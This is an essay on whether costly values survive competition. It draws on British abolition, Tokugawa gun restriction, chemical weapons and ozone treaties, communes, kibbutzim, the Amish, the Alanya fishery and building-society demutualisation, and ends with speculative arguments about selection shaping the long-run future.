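In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and from bringing more slaves into Britain's West Indian colonies. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves already there. The Royal Navy and British diplomats also worked to stop other countries' slave ships, and this took until 1867. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

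Britain had dominated the slave trade before giving it up. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. Rich countries' development aid between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid tied to the donor's own exports, averaged 0.23 per cent. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

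Very little of the 1.78 per cent was government spending. Patrols, courts and diplomacy came to 0.05 per cent of national income, and compensation to slave owners to 0.09. Most of the rest was lost business, including 0.55 for the slave trade itself and 0.54 for exports to the West Indies. The items add up to 1.95, and the excess equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so two items may overlap. The estimate therefore depends mainly on what the slave trade and the plantations would have earned if Parliament had not intervened, which nobody could observe.

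Britain's rivals took over the business it gave up. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar was 15 per cent. Slave traders avoided the British navy by sailing under the flags of countries whose ships it had no right to search, often the American flag. According to an abstract by the historian David Eltis (Omohundro Institute, 2009), the British and American bans of 1807 affected only the northern of two Atlantic slave trades, and by the 1820s total traffic was almost back to its late-eighteenth-century level.

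Competition between sugar economies thus worked strongly against the British policy. Britain could afford to lose that competition because West Indian sugar was worth only about 4 per cent of its national income. An independent Jamaica living on sugar would have found the same policy much harder to sustain.

### Why Parliament kept paying

Many supporters of abolition knew that it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, formed the core of the movement. They worshipped outside the established Church or were breaking away from it. Kaufmann and Pape describe them as less concerned with the equality of all people than with the state of England. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the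 whole nation, and a loss of trade seemed minor compared with that danger.

Dissenters could not have passed the laws alone. In 1807 the three largest sects made up about 3.5 per cent of English adults, and few of their members could vote. The Whigs, who then dominated the government, wanted reforms, and abolition met the least resistance of these. Some conservatives preferred it to giving more people the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling two factions trade votes, but here the politicians accepted a moral faction's programme and got mainly respectability in return.

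After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In national elections between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. If a third of the Dissenters had switched parties, the gap would have moved by 14 points, enough to decide most of those elections. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the duties that protected British colonial sugar from cheaper, slave-grown sugar. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted the government, and it fell.

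Abolitionists lost this argument in 1846, when Parliament equalised the sugar duties. Protecting free-grown sugar was costing British consumers at least £5 million a year, and the free-trade campaign had by then mobilised enough people to outweigh the Dissenters. Brazil and Cuba then grew more sugar and bought more slaves, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year. Britain's commitment to abolition had survived decades of competition from foreign planters, but organised opposition at home defeated it on the sugar duties.

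The naval patrols continued, and in 1850 Parliament defeated an attempt to withdraw them from West Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on electoral arithmetic. The findings are compatible, since a member could vote from conviction and also owe his seat to Dissenters who shared that conviction.

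Britain eventually removed the competitive disadvantage by force. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Britain was more careful with strong countries. It let a search agreement with France lapse in 1845 and twice backed down in disputes with the United States, which accepted searches only in 1862. Cuba, the last large importer of slaves, stopped in 1867. The norm against the slave trade spread partly because a powerful state made weaker ones adopt it, much as conquest spreads norms in the models, although Britain had not become powerful by opposing the trade.

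### Whether slavery was already in decline

Abolition would be a poor example of a chosen value if the business Britain gave up was already failing. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it was. In *Tawney Lecture 2019*, Wright (2020) summarises the thesis as the claim that slavery was vital to the growth of British industry and commerce in the eighteenth century, but that Britain no longer needed it in the nineteenth. On this view, abolitionists supplied a moral reason for something that economic change would have brought about anyway.

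Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued the opposite, that public pressure forced Britain to damage a slave economy near its peak. He based this on trade figures which, according to the New York Review of Books, show that the West Indian share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after Parliament had cut off the supply of slaves. Most historians came to agree with Drescher, and Kaufmann and Pape treat the decline thesis as discredited.

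Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, reopened the question by pointing out that both sides had relied on London sugar prices. Those prices included the cost of shipping, which rose in wartime, and reflected general inflation. Suppose sugar sells in London for 60 shillings and costs 10 to ship, so the planter receives 50. Later it sells for 65 but costs 20 to ship, and other goods have become 50 per cent more expensive. The planter now receives 45 shillings, which buy what 30 used to, so his real income from the sugar has fallen by 40 per cent even though the London price rose. Ryden used records from Jamaican estates and found a real fall of just over 40 per cent between 1795 and 1807, which he blamed on overproduction.

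Output can reach a record while profits fall, so Drescher's trade figures are compatible with Ryden's prices. Low profits may help explain why planters failed to stop the ban in 1807. They explain much less about the following sixty years, when foreign planters were using slave labour to take over the market. But if British planters would have done badly anyway, the true cost of the policy was below 1.78 per cent, because most of that figure is lost trade. The campaign would still have been costly, but how costly is uncertain.

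### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths copied them so quickly that by 1575 one army had 10,000 gunners. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then abandoned firearms for more than two centuries. His main explanation, according to Watt's review *A Giant Step Back* (1979), was that samurai had spent their lives mastering the sword and resented peasants who could shoot them after a little training. The government therefore took control of gun-making and allowed very little of it. Perrin concluded that people can control technology and need not use whatever they invent.

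Japanese historians reject much of this account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that villagers kept large numbers of guns throughout the period, mostly for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1745, 955 households around one mountain had 436 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The regulations mostly concerned who could carry swords in public, and were meant to set the warrior class apart.

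Japan did give up something, though. The gunsmiths of Sakai, a major centre of production, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by around 1700. Flintlocks, which had replaced matchlocks in Europe, remained curiosities in Japan. Guns became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for warriors, which Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, connects with the transition from war to peace. People also stopped shooting one another. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to destroy any village that used guns in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other.

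This restraint did little harm while Japan was at peace. After the government put down a rebellion in 1638, the country had no major war for two centuries. The regional lords might have rearmed, but the shogun, the military ruler, kept their families in the capital as hostages and restricted their weapons. Assadi lists three safeguards against an unchosen future: a world government, strong coordination and a strong advantage for defenders. Inside Japan, the shogunate in effect did the job of the first. Against foreigners, Japan relied on distance and tight limits on trade, and no European power tried to conquer it.

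The arrival of American warships in 1853 showed how far Japanese weapons had fallen behind, and Japan rearmed. Watt doubts that an episode in a closed, feudal country at peace proves Perrin's general claim about technology. That doubt seems right even without the historians' corrections. The policy also partly served the rulers' interests by protecting them from rebellion.

### Poison gas

An early attempt to limit chemical weapons failed. In 1899 European powers meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany got around the wording of the agreement by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its enemies soon used gas too. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead.

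The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let countries make and store it. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so for them the treaty amounted to a promise not to use it first. Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks in the Second World War, but none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

They had practical reasons to hold back. The wind could change and blow gas back over the side that released it, masks protected trained troops, and contaminated ground slowed an advance. They worried more about retaliation. Germany had nerve agents, which were much deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts suspected that the Allies had them too. By 1944 Allied bombers could reach almost any German city.

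Where gas was used, the victims usually could not retaliate with gas. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The German government that refrained from using gas on the battlefield murdered Jews and other prisoners with it in extermination camps. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. If moral revulsion had been the main restraint, it should have protected these people as well.

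The norm probably had some effect of its own. President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. American troops then attacked Japanese garrisons in caves and tunnels without using gas, though it might have saved many American lives. Japan could have retaliated against Chinese troops but had no practical way to gas American cities. The norm may also have contributed to the low military value of gas, which was itself a reason for restraint. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro has argued that officers who disliked chemical warfare did little to prepare for it, which left their armies poorly prepared to use gas when war came.

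The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans making and storing chemical weapons, provides for inspections and restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The major powers gave up little, because they had nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and its government used sarin again in 2017. Inspections and near-universal membership have kept such attacks rare, but they could not stop a government that thought gas would help it survive and had a powerful ally to shield it.

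### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals for refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up would pay for the change, while every other country shared the benefit. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and soon strengthened the agreement into a near-total ban. Every UN member state has joined.

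The sacrifice was small, because manufacturers could replace CFCs in most aerosols cheaply and chemical companies developed substitutes for refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, came to favour international limits, which would bind its competitors and create a market for the new products. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion over the long run, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The agency put the benefit at about $1.3 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone, so on those figures a government that cared only about its own citizens would have acted.

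Poorer countries had less to gain and more difficulty paying, so the protocol gave them extra time and a fund to cover the added expense. It also barred members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with nonmembers. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by continuing to use CFCs in its refrigerators and earns $50 million a year from exporting the refrigerators. Once members account for more than a fifth of its export market, staying out costs more than it saves. Each new member therefore made joining more attractive to the rest, creating the same kind of tipping point that makes a norm stable in models of equilibrium selection.

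Members report their own production, but they cannot easily hide large violations, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where monitoring stations can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about the middle of the century. The protocol shows that governments can coordinate against a harmful practice, but it provides little evidence about whether they will make a sacrifice for a value.

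### Which protections recur

| | Cost of restraint | Who could exploit it | Main protections | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | High | Other slave-trading countries | Naval and economic dominance; Dissenters' votes | 1807–67, until rivals stopped too |
| Guns in Japan | Low until the 1850s | Regional lords; distant foreign powers | Central control, peace and isolation | About two centuries, until foreign warships came |
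| Poison gas | Low against well-prepared enemies | Any country with a chemical industry | Fear of retaliation; later, inspection | Since 1925, with serious breaches |
| CFCs | Low | Any producer outside the treaty | Substitutes, trade penalties and monitoring | Since 1989 |

States that gave up an advantage were most often protected because they lost little by it, and in those cases the restraint is weak evidence of how strongly they held the value behind it. Dominance protected two others, Britain through its power at sea and the shogun through his power over the lords. The treaties on poison gas and CFCs rely on members being able to detect cheating and make it unprofitable.

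Only the campaign against the slave trade put a value under heavy pressure for a long time. Britain continued it for decades while knowingly losing markets to rivals, so economic competition does not always override what people want. But Britain was risking some of its wealth and a few alliances, and its independence was never in serious danger. Japan's rulers did face that danger in the 1850s, and they rearmed. No government in the four cases knowingly accepted conquest to preserve a value.

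Failed attempts attract less attention than successful ones. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, nearly four decades before Parliament voted to free Britain's slaves. Napoleon, who wanted the sugar colonies to be profitable again, restored it in 1802. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive case on record, and they found no other that clearly met their definition of costly moral action. Such cases can show that a state is able to keep to a value that costs it money, but not how likely it is to succeed, because nobody has counted the attempts that failed.

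## Which communities and organisations kept costly values

Researchers have counted failed communes more thoroughly than failed attempts by states. Communes, sects and mutual societies live by unusual rules inside ordinary countries, so they have to keep members who could live more comfortably nearby. They compete for people and money but seldom face conquest, because the surrounding state usually handles defence.

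### American communes

Americans founded hundreds of communes in the nineteenth century, and most soon collapsed. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 and found that 39 per cent of the religious ones lasted twenty years, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. Sosis and Eric Bressler then examined 83 of these communes more closely, 30 religious and 53 secular, in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They counted the demands each commune made of its members, such as giving up alcohol, handing over property, wearing plain clothes or avoiding outsiders.

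Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no difference.

Sosis and Bressler tested the theory that burdensome demands screen out uncommitted people. Suppose living in a commune is worth 5 units a year to anyone, but daily prayers and a ban on tobacco take away 2 units from a believer and 6 from someone who only wants free meals. Believers gain 3 units by joining and freeloaders lose 1, so the commune doesn't need to work out who is sincere.

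The same reasoning apparently doesn't hold for secular communes, although it should. One suggested reason is that believers treat sacred rules as beyond question, whereas members of secular communes keep asking whether a rule is worth the trouble. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) later found a similar gap in a comparison of 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that demand a great deal of their members. The groups' demands did not account for how much members trusted one another.

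It is less certain that religion itself kept communes alive. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and found no significant direct effect of religion after controlling for other differences. The number of residents, ownership of the land and the commune's age did matter. They point out that most earlier research had simply compared religious communes with secular ones. But religion may help a commune grow or buy land, and an analysis that holds size and ownership constant would miss that part of its effect.

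### Equal sharing in the kibbutzim

From 1910 onwards, mostly young socialist immigrants founded Israel's kibbutzim, communities in which every member received an equal share of the income, whatever job they did. By 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members, and nearly all still shared income equally.

An economist would expect such a system to fail because able people would leave, less able people would join, and everyone would work less hard. There is some evidence of the first two. In a sample linking the 1983 and 1995 censuses, 343 of 1,577 members left between those years, and the better educated and more skilled were more likely to leave. People who joined from outside had earned about 20 per cent less than those who did not join. There is less evidence of slacking. Members reported longer working weeks than other Jewish Israelis in every census from 1961 to 1995, although in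 later surveys the more equal kibbutzim rated their own work ethic lower.

Kibbutzim had several defences. Applicants lived there on trial for a year or two before the members voted on them. People worked and ate together, so everyone knew who was idle. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the mood around him at dinner made him leave the next morning. Members also owned nothing they could take with them, so anyone who left kept their skills but lost their house, as the economist Ran Abramitzky pointed out in Stanford Magazine.

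*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) models common property as what made equal sharing possible in a kibbutz, because it gave high earners a reason to stay. Suppose half the members could earn 120 outside and half could earn 80, and they earn the same amounts inside. Equal sharing gives everyone 100. If the common property is worth another 30 a year to each member, high earners get 130 and stay. If debts cut that benefit to 10, they get 110 and have reason to leave. The kibbutz can keep them by letting all members keep half of their earnings and share the rest, which gives high earners 120, as much as they could earn outside.

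Israeli kibbutzim faced an unplanned test of their commitment to equality in the mid-1980s, when the government raised interest rates to stop inflation and those that had borrowed heavily could not pay their debts. A boom in high technology then raised the wages that skilled members could earn elsewhere. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. Ideology also helped preserve equality, but wealth explained more of the difference, and ideology had no clear effect on who left. According to a review of Abramitzky's book on the kibbutz, the figures on leavers cover only 1983 to 1995, so they may not describe calmer decades.

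Later evidence makes ideology look even weaker, because stronger socialist convictions seem only to have delayed the loss of full equality. In 2004, kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to have kept full equality than those in the other. Getz and Goldemberg's survey *Communal and Mixed Kibbutzim* (2026) found that this difference had practically vanished by the end of 2025, when 11 per cent of kibbutzim in one federation and 12 per cent in the other were still communal.

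Thirty-three kibbutzim remained communal, down from 39 five years earlier. Seven are mixed, meaning new members keep their own earnings while older members still share theirs, so the sharing members will die out. Four have decided to give up the communal system. Most of the 33 now charge for meals in the dining hall and allow private cars.

Members chose these changes in the everyday sense, by voting for them, though the founders almost certainly would not have. Later generations were born into the kibbutz and cared less about socialism. This change in what members wanted, along with pressure from outside, had weakened the norm before anyone voted on it.

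### How the Amish decide about machines

The Amish are Christians, mostly in the rural United States, who travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of modern technology, though they don't reject machines on principle. Each church district has its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on dress, transport, tools and much else.

A few members of an Amish district often start using a new device before anyone has ruled on it, and their neighbours and ministers watch how it affects family and church life. Bishops discuss it with bishops from nearby districts. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members of each district, women as well as men, review its rules, the Ordnung, and say whether they can accept them. If too many cannot, the district may postpone communion.

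The result is often a compromise. Many districts forbade telephones in the house but allowed one in a shed shared by several families, so that people could call a doctor without spending the evening on the phone. Members may ride in a hired car but not own one, because ownership would make it easy to live and work far apart. Each district sets its own rules, and a family that finds them too strict or too lax can move.

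People join the Amish church by baptism, usually around the age of twenty. Members who later break the rules may face excommunication and shunning, in which relatives and neighbours limit their dealings with them. Someone who never joins can leave without this penalty. The Amish thus screen their own children at an age when they know what they would be giving up.

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, the Amish numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. They founded 43 new settlements in the preceding year, and no existing settlement dissolved. Few outsiders join, but couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children are eventually baptised.

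With exactly five children per couple and 85 per cent retention, each Amish couple adds 4.25 members to the next generation, so the church slightly more than doubles each generation. After four generations, 100 members would have become about 2,000. If 100 of their neighbours had 1.6 children per couple, and every child took up the parents' way of life, their number would fall to 41. The Amish would still grow if 59 per cent of their children left the church. But growth may be slowing. The increase since 2017 implies a doubling in about 22 years, while the latest year's increase of 2.5 per cent implies 28 years.

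Amish norms spread by the slowest route, in which the group grows and founds daughter groups without outsiders copying its norms. Amish children learn mainly from their parents and other Amish, so children from large families learn to have large families themselves. The reverse happened in Italy, where women learned from friends to have small families.

High birth rates can therefore sustain a way of life that leaves its followers with less income and schooling. The restrictions on technology plausibly contribute to the high retention, since a young adult who left school at fourteen and has no driving licence would find it harder to leave. These figures do not establish that causal link, however. As pacifists, the Amish also rely on the state to defend them, and they rely on a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that exempted their children from high school.

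### Taking turns at Alanya

From about 1960, growing numbers of fishers in Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, crowded the best sites and set nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. According to the SES Library, a database of case studies on shared resources, they took about 15 years to work out a remedy, longer than the decade in Smith's account. *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (Berkes, 1986) describes the fishery in 1976–78, when about 100 fishers worked from 45 small boats.

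Elinor Ostrom described the system in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Each September the fishers listed every licensed fisher there and every usable site, spacing the sites so that a net at one did not block fish from the next. They drew lots for starting sites. From September to January each boat moved one site east every day, and from January to May one site west. The fish migrate along the coast and back during those months, so the rotation gave every boat a similar chance of catching them.

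Enforcement took little effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site arrived at dawn and objected loudly if someone else's net was there. The other fishers backed the rightful holder because their own turns were coming, and they settled most disputes in the coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why a lottery like this can sustain itself. Suppose a good site yields 10 and a poor one 4, and two boats that tangle at the good site get 3 each. Without a draw, both may head for the good site. A fisher who draws the poor site earns 4 by going there and 3 by intruding on the good one, so he does better to comply. Over many days, each fisher averages 7.

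Ostrom compared Alanya with communities that had managed pastures, forests or irrigation for 100 to 1,000 years, and drew eight design principles from the long-lived ones. These communities set clear limits on what they were managing and who could use it. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who lived under the rules could help to change them. The people who watched for cheating were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. People could get disputes heard quickly and cheaply, and governments left them free to organise. In large systems, small units ran their own affairs inside bigger ones.

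Alanya met only some of these, and Ostrom rated it fragile. It had no firm way to stop more boats from joining. Alanya is also a mild test of a costly value, because each fisher gave up the best site on most days but caught more over the season. Once everyone followed the rotation, self-interest was enough to keep it going.

### How British building societies voted themselves away

A building society takes savings and lends them as mortgages, and its savers and borrowers own it. Building societies dominated the British mortgage market for most of the twentieth century. With no shareholders to pay, they built up reserves over generations. A 1986 Act let them compete more freely with banks and, if their members agreed, become banks themselves.

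Members who voted for conversion received shares or cash, largely from their society's reserves. The Independent's *There's still room for the mutuals* reported that Bradford & Bingley's members got about £730 each when they ended 149 years of mutual ownership. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* argues that dead members had built the reserves and future members had some claim on them, but neither could vote. Managers had their own reason to recommend conversion, because it usually raised their pay and status.

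The prospect of a windfall also changed the membership. Thousands of people, whom the press called carpetbaggers, opened accounts to vote for conversion, and The Independent reported that some societies raised their minimum deposit to as much as £5,000 to keep them out. Suppose a society of 100 voters needs a three-quarters majority to convert, and the motion fails because only 70 are in favour. If 30 carpetbaggers then join, it passes with 100 votes out of 130, though none of the original members has changed their mind.

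Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, examined each conversion and rejected the explanation that banks were simply outcompeting the mutuals. Changes in the market gave lenders several workable strategies, and only small societies that larger companies took over had no real alternative to conversion. Later events support this, since none of the converted societies is still an independent bank. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* records that Bradford & Bingley became a bank in December 2000 and that its mortgages ended up in state hands in September 2008.

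Nationwide, which stayed mutual, is still in business. In 1997 it began requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to charity, which removed carpetbaggers' reason to join but left existing members' claims alone. The next year, its members narrowly defeated a motion to convert.

The conversions were chosen, if the test is what people would have decided together, because the members did decide together. But no single group of members had created the value they gave up. A norm can evidently fail without a stronger competitor if the people who happen to hold it can sell it.

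### Groups that left no survivors to study

Looking only at groups that lasted can make almost any feature seem protective. Suppose ten of 100 sects survive for a century, and nine of those ten demand heavy sacrifices. Sacrifice then seems to explain their survival. But if 81 of the 90 sects that failed also demanded heavy sacrifices, the proportion is 90% in both groups, and sacrifice made no difference.

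The evidence on communes is the best protected against survivorship bias, because Sosis and Bressler included communes that failed. However, communes that broke up within months may have left too few records to code. The modern sample includes only communes that were running in 1995, many of which had already survived their first few years. If religion mainly helps communes during those years, this sample would understate its effect. The research on kibbutzim covers both those that kept equality and those that abandoned it, but people study kibbutzim because they did so much better than other communes.

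Ostrom deliberately looked for failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, in the Bay of Izmir and at Bodrum. Fishers there used different kinds of gear, had conflicting interests and never agreed on limits. Most people forget to compare the North American Amish with those of Europe, who shared their faith and origins but were few and scattered. The last European Amish congregation merged with a Mennonite one in 1937.

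### What held the rules in place

| | Screening | Cost of leaving | Who notices a breach | Can members cash in the assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious communes | Demands that put off the half-hearted | Often the property handed over on joining | Housemates and workmates | Usually not |
| Kibbutzim | Trial period and vote | Share of the common property | Workmates and fellow diners | Not under the original rules |
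| Amish | Baptism as an adult | Ties to family and church | A district of 20 to 40 households | Families own their farms |
| Alanya | Local fishing licence | Place in the rotation | Whoever's turn it is | Nothing to divide |
| Building societies | A small deposit | Almost none | Boards and regulators | Yes, by voting to convert |

Screening excludes people who never shared the value, whereas exit costs retain members who have stopped sharing it. A community that relies on exit costs may therefore fill up with members who stay for the property and would gladly change the rules. This seems to have happened in many kibbutzim.

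Groups that rely on neighbours to monitor each other can only grow so large. The communal kibbutzim average 312 members, and Amish districts are smaller still. Amish districts hold services in members' houses and divide when they outgrow them, so the Amish can number hundreds of thousands while each person still answers to a few dozen families. Building societies had millions of members who never met and so could not monitor each other in this way.

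A ban on cashing in a group's assets protects a value from the people who hold it, but only while the ban is harder to change than the value. Kibbutz by-laws barred members from dividing the property even if the kibbutz dissolved. Seven communal kibbutzim have since assigned assets, or the income from them, to individual members, and all seven are mixed, discussing a change or already committed to one. An assessment of any such arrangement, including the legal structures of AI companies, should check who can amend the ban and what they would gain by doing so.

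A value is most likely to last when it helps its holders survive, but then it is unclear whether they kept it against competitive pressure. Assadi mentions features of the world religions that have lasted without seeming to be the most competitive option. The Amish show why such examples need caution, because rules that look like a handicap may belong to a way of life whose followers grow in number faster than their neighbours. The Shakers, another American sect, are a clearer case of a value that put its holders at a serious disadvantage. They required celibacy and relied on converts and adopted children for new members. They had several thousand members before the Civil War and now have only two or three, who still keep the rule.

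## Arguments about whether competition will shape the long-run future

The Amish and the kibbutzim could keep unusual rules partly because a state protected them from conquest. Nobody protects states in the same way, so a country that gives up an advantage has to rely on its own strength, agreements with rivals or luck. Writers on the far future disagree about whether competition will keep determining which values last. Their arguments are more speculative than the historical evidence because they concern technologies that don't exist yet and periods longer than any historical record.

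### What could stop competition from deciding

Assadi argues that humanity can choose its future only if at least one of three conditions holds. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Strong coordination among many countries could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals.

A world government would need a monopoly on legitimate force over all of humanity. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A state could conquer the rest if its economy grew far faster than theirs. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That seems too high, because a country that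 outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would go from 15 per cent to about 76. Weaker countries with nuclear weapons might still hold off such a country.

Coordination is difficult because sovereign states cannot easily bind themselves to agreements. If two countries dispute some land and agree that the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the land 60–40 and avoid the destruction. But the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including money held in escrow and "treaty bots", machines that the two sides build together to enforce a deal. But shared machines can contain hidden tricks. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly give false results. The winning program could pass off an object with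 very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean as an example of defensive advantage. Farmers took over the mainland but had no ships that could reach the islands, so the islanders could go on foraging. The expansion of the universe may eventually protect distant civilisations in the same way, by permanently separating groups of galaxies. That will take tens of billions of years, and a community would have to keep its values until then.

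### A lower bound on the probability

If all three conditions fail, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. On that assumption, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three fail:

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)**

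Assadi gives no numbers. As an illustration, probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 multiply to about 0.45. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity does not survive or loses control of its AI systems. If that chance is 10 per cent, the figure falls to about 0.40.

The formula is most useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working faces a risk of at least 12.5 per cent. To lower that bound to 1 per cent, they would have to be about 78 per cent confident of each safeguard in turn.

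The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three safeguards fail, which is open to doubt. Competition might be too weak to matter even without them, or it might favour something people would have chosen anyway. If the failure of all three had only a 60 per cent chance of leading to an evolutionary future, the bound in the illustration would fall from 45 per cent to 27 per cent.

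### Why the present may be unusual

Many countries have policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many governments restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and pollution leads to lost working hours and more medical care. If countries can make such choices without serious consequences, competition may already have lost much of its power. Assadi gives two reasons to think this freedom is temporary.

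Most people now live well above subsistence, so they can spend time and money on things that bring no competitive advantage. But incomes cannot grow forever if there is a limit to what people can get out of a fixed stock of resources. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would become about 400 million times larger in a thousand years. Once growth stopped, a rising population could push incomes back towards subsistence. A few groups that kept having large families would be enough to cause this, even with birth rates falling overall.

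The other reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. The estimate from New Guinea is that a useful norm takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread by one group replacing another. If new technology changes which norms are useful every fifty years, none of them stays useful long enough to spread this way. Selection could catch up if technological progress slowed or stopped. The argument is weaker when norms spread by imitation. Meiji Japan copied foreign institutions within a generation, so rapid change does not protect every value from selection.

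Trying to prevent value erosion may not achieve much. Assadi defines the tractability of value erosion as its probability if nobody makes an effort to prevent it, minus its probability if people make the best effort that can reasonably be expected. If effort reduced the risk from 30 per cent to 28 per cent, the tractability would be 2 percentage points. Assadi suspects that tractability is low, because the more history depends on competition, the less reason there is to expect a decision to change it.

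Trying could also make things worse, since a world government might become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi therefore thinks promoting coordination between states may be more promising.

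### Hanson's argument that selection is now too weak

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry about the present. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that leaves the road if the driver's corrections can't keep up with the bends. He argues that cultures stay adaptive, meaning good at surviving and growing, only if there are many different ones and selection removes the failures faster than norms become maladaptive.

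Hanson argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Conditions changed slowly, and when a culture adopted harmful norms, war, famine or disease often let its neighbours replace it. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and elites around the world have come to share similar norms. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival, and cultures rarely die out. Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. He uses "drift" for any change that selection does not keep in check, including a predictable return to older habits, such as more leisure and less religion.

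Hanson is concerned with norms that conformity holds in place, so that people who break them alone are worse off. Equilibrium selection works on such norms, and it needs groups that differ and compete. Hanson excludes technology and business practices, which a single firm can change and competition still improves quickly.

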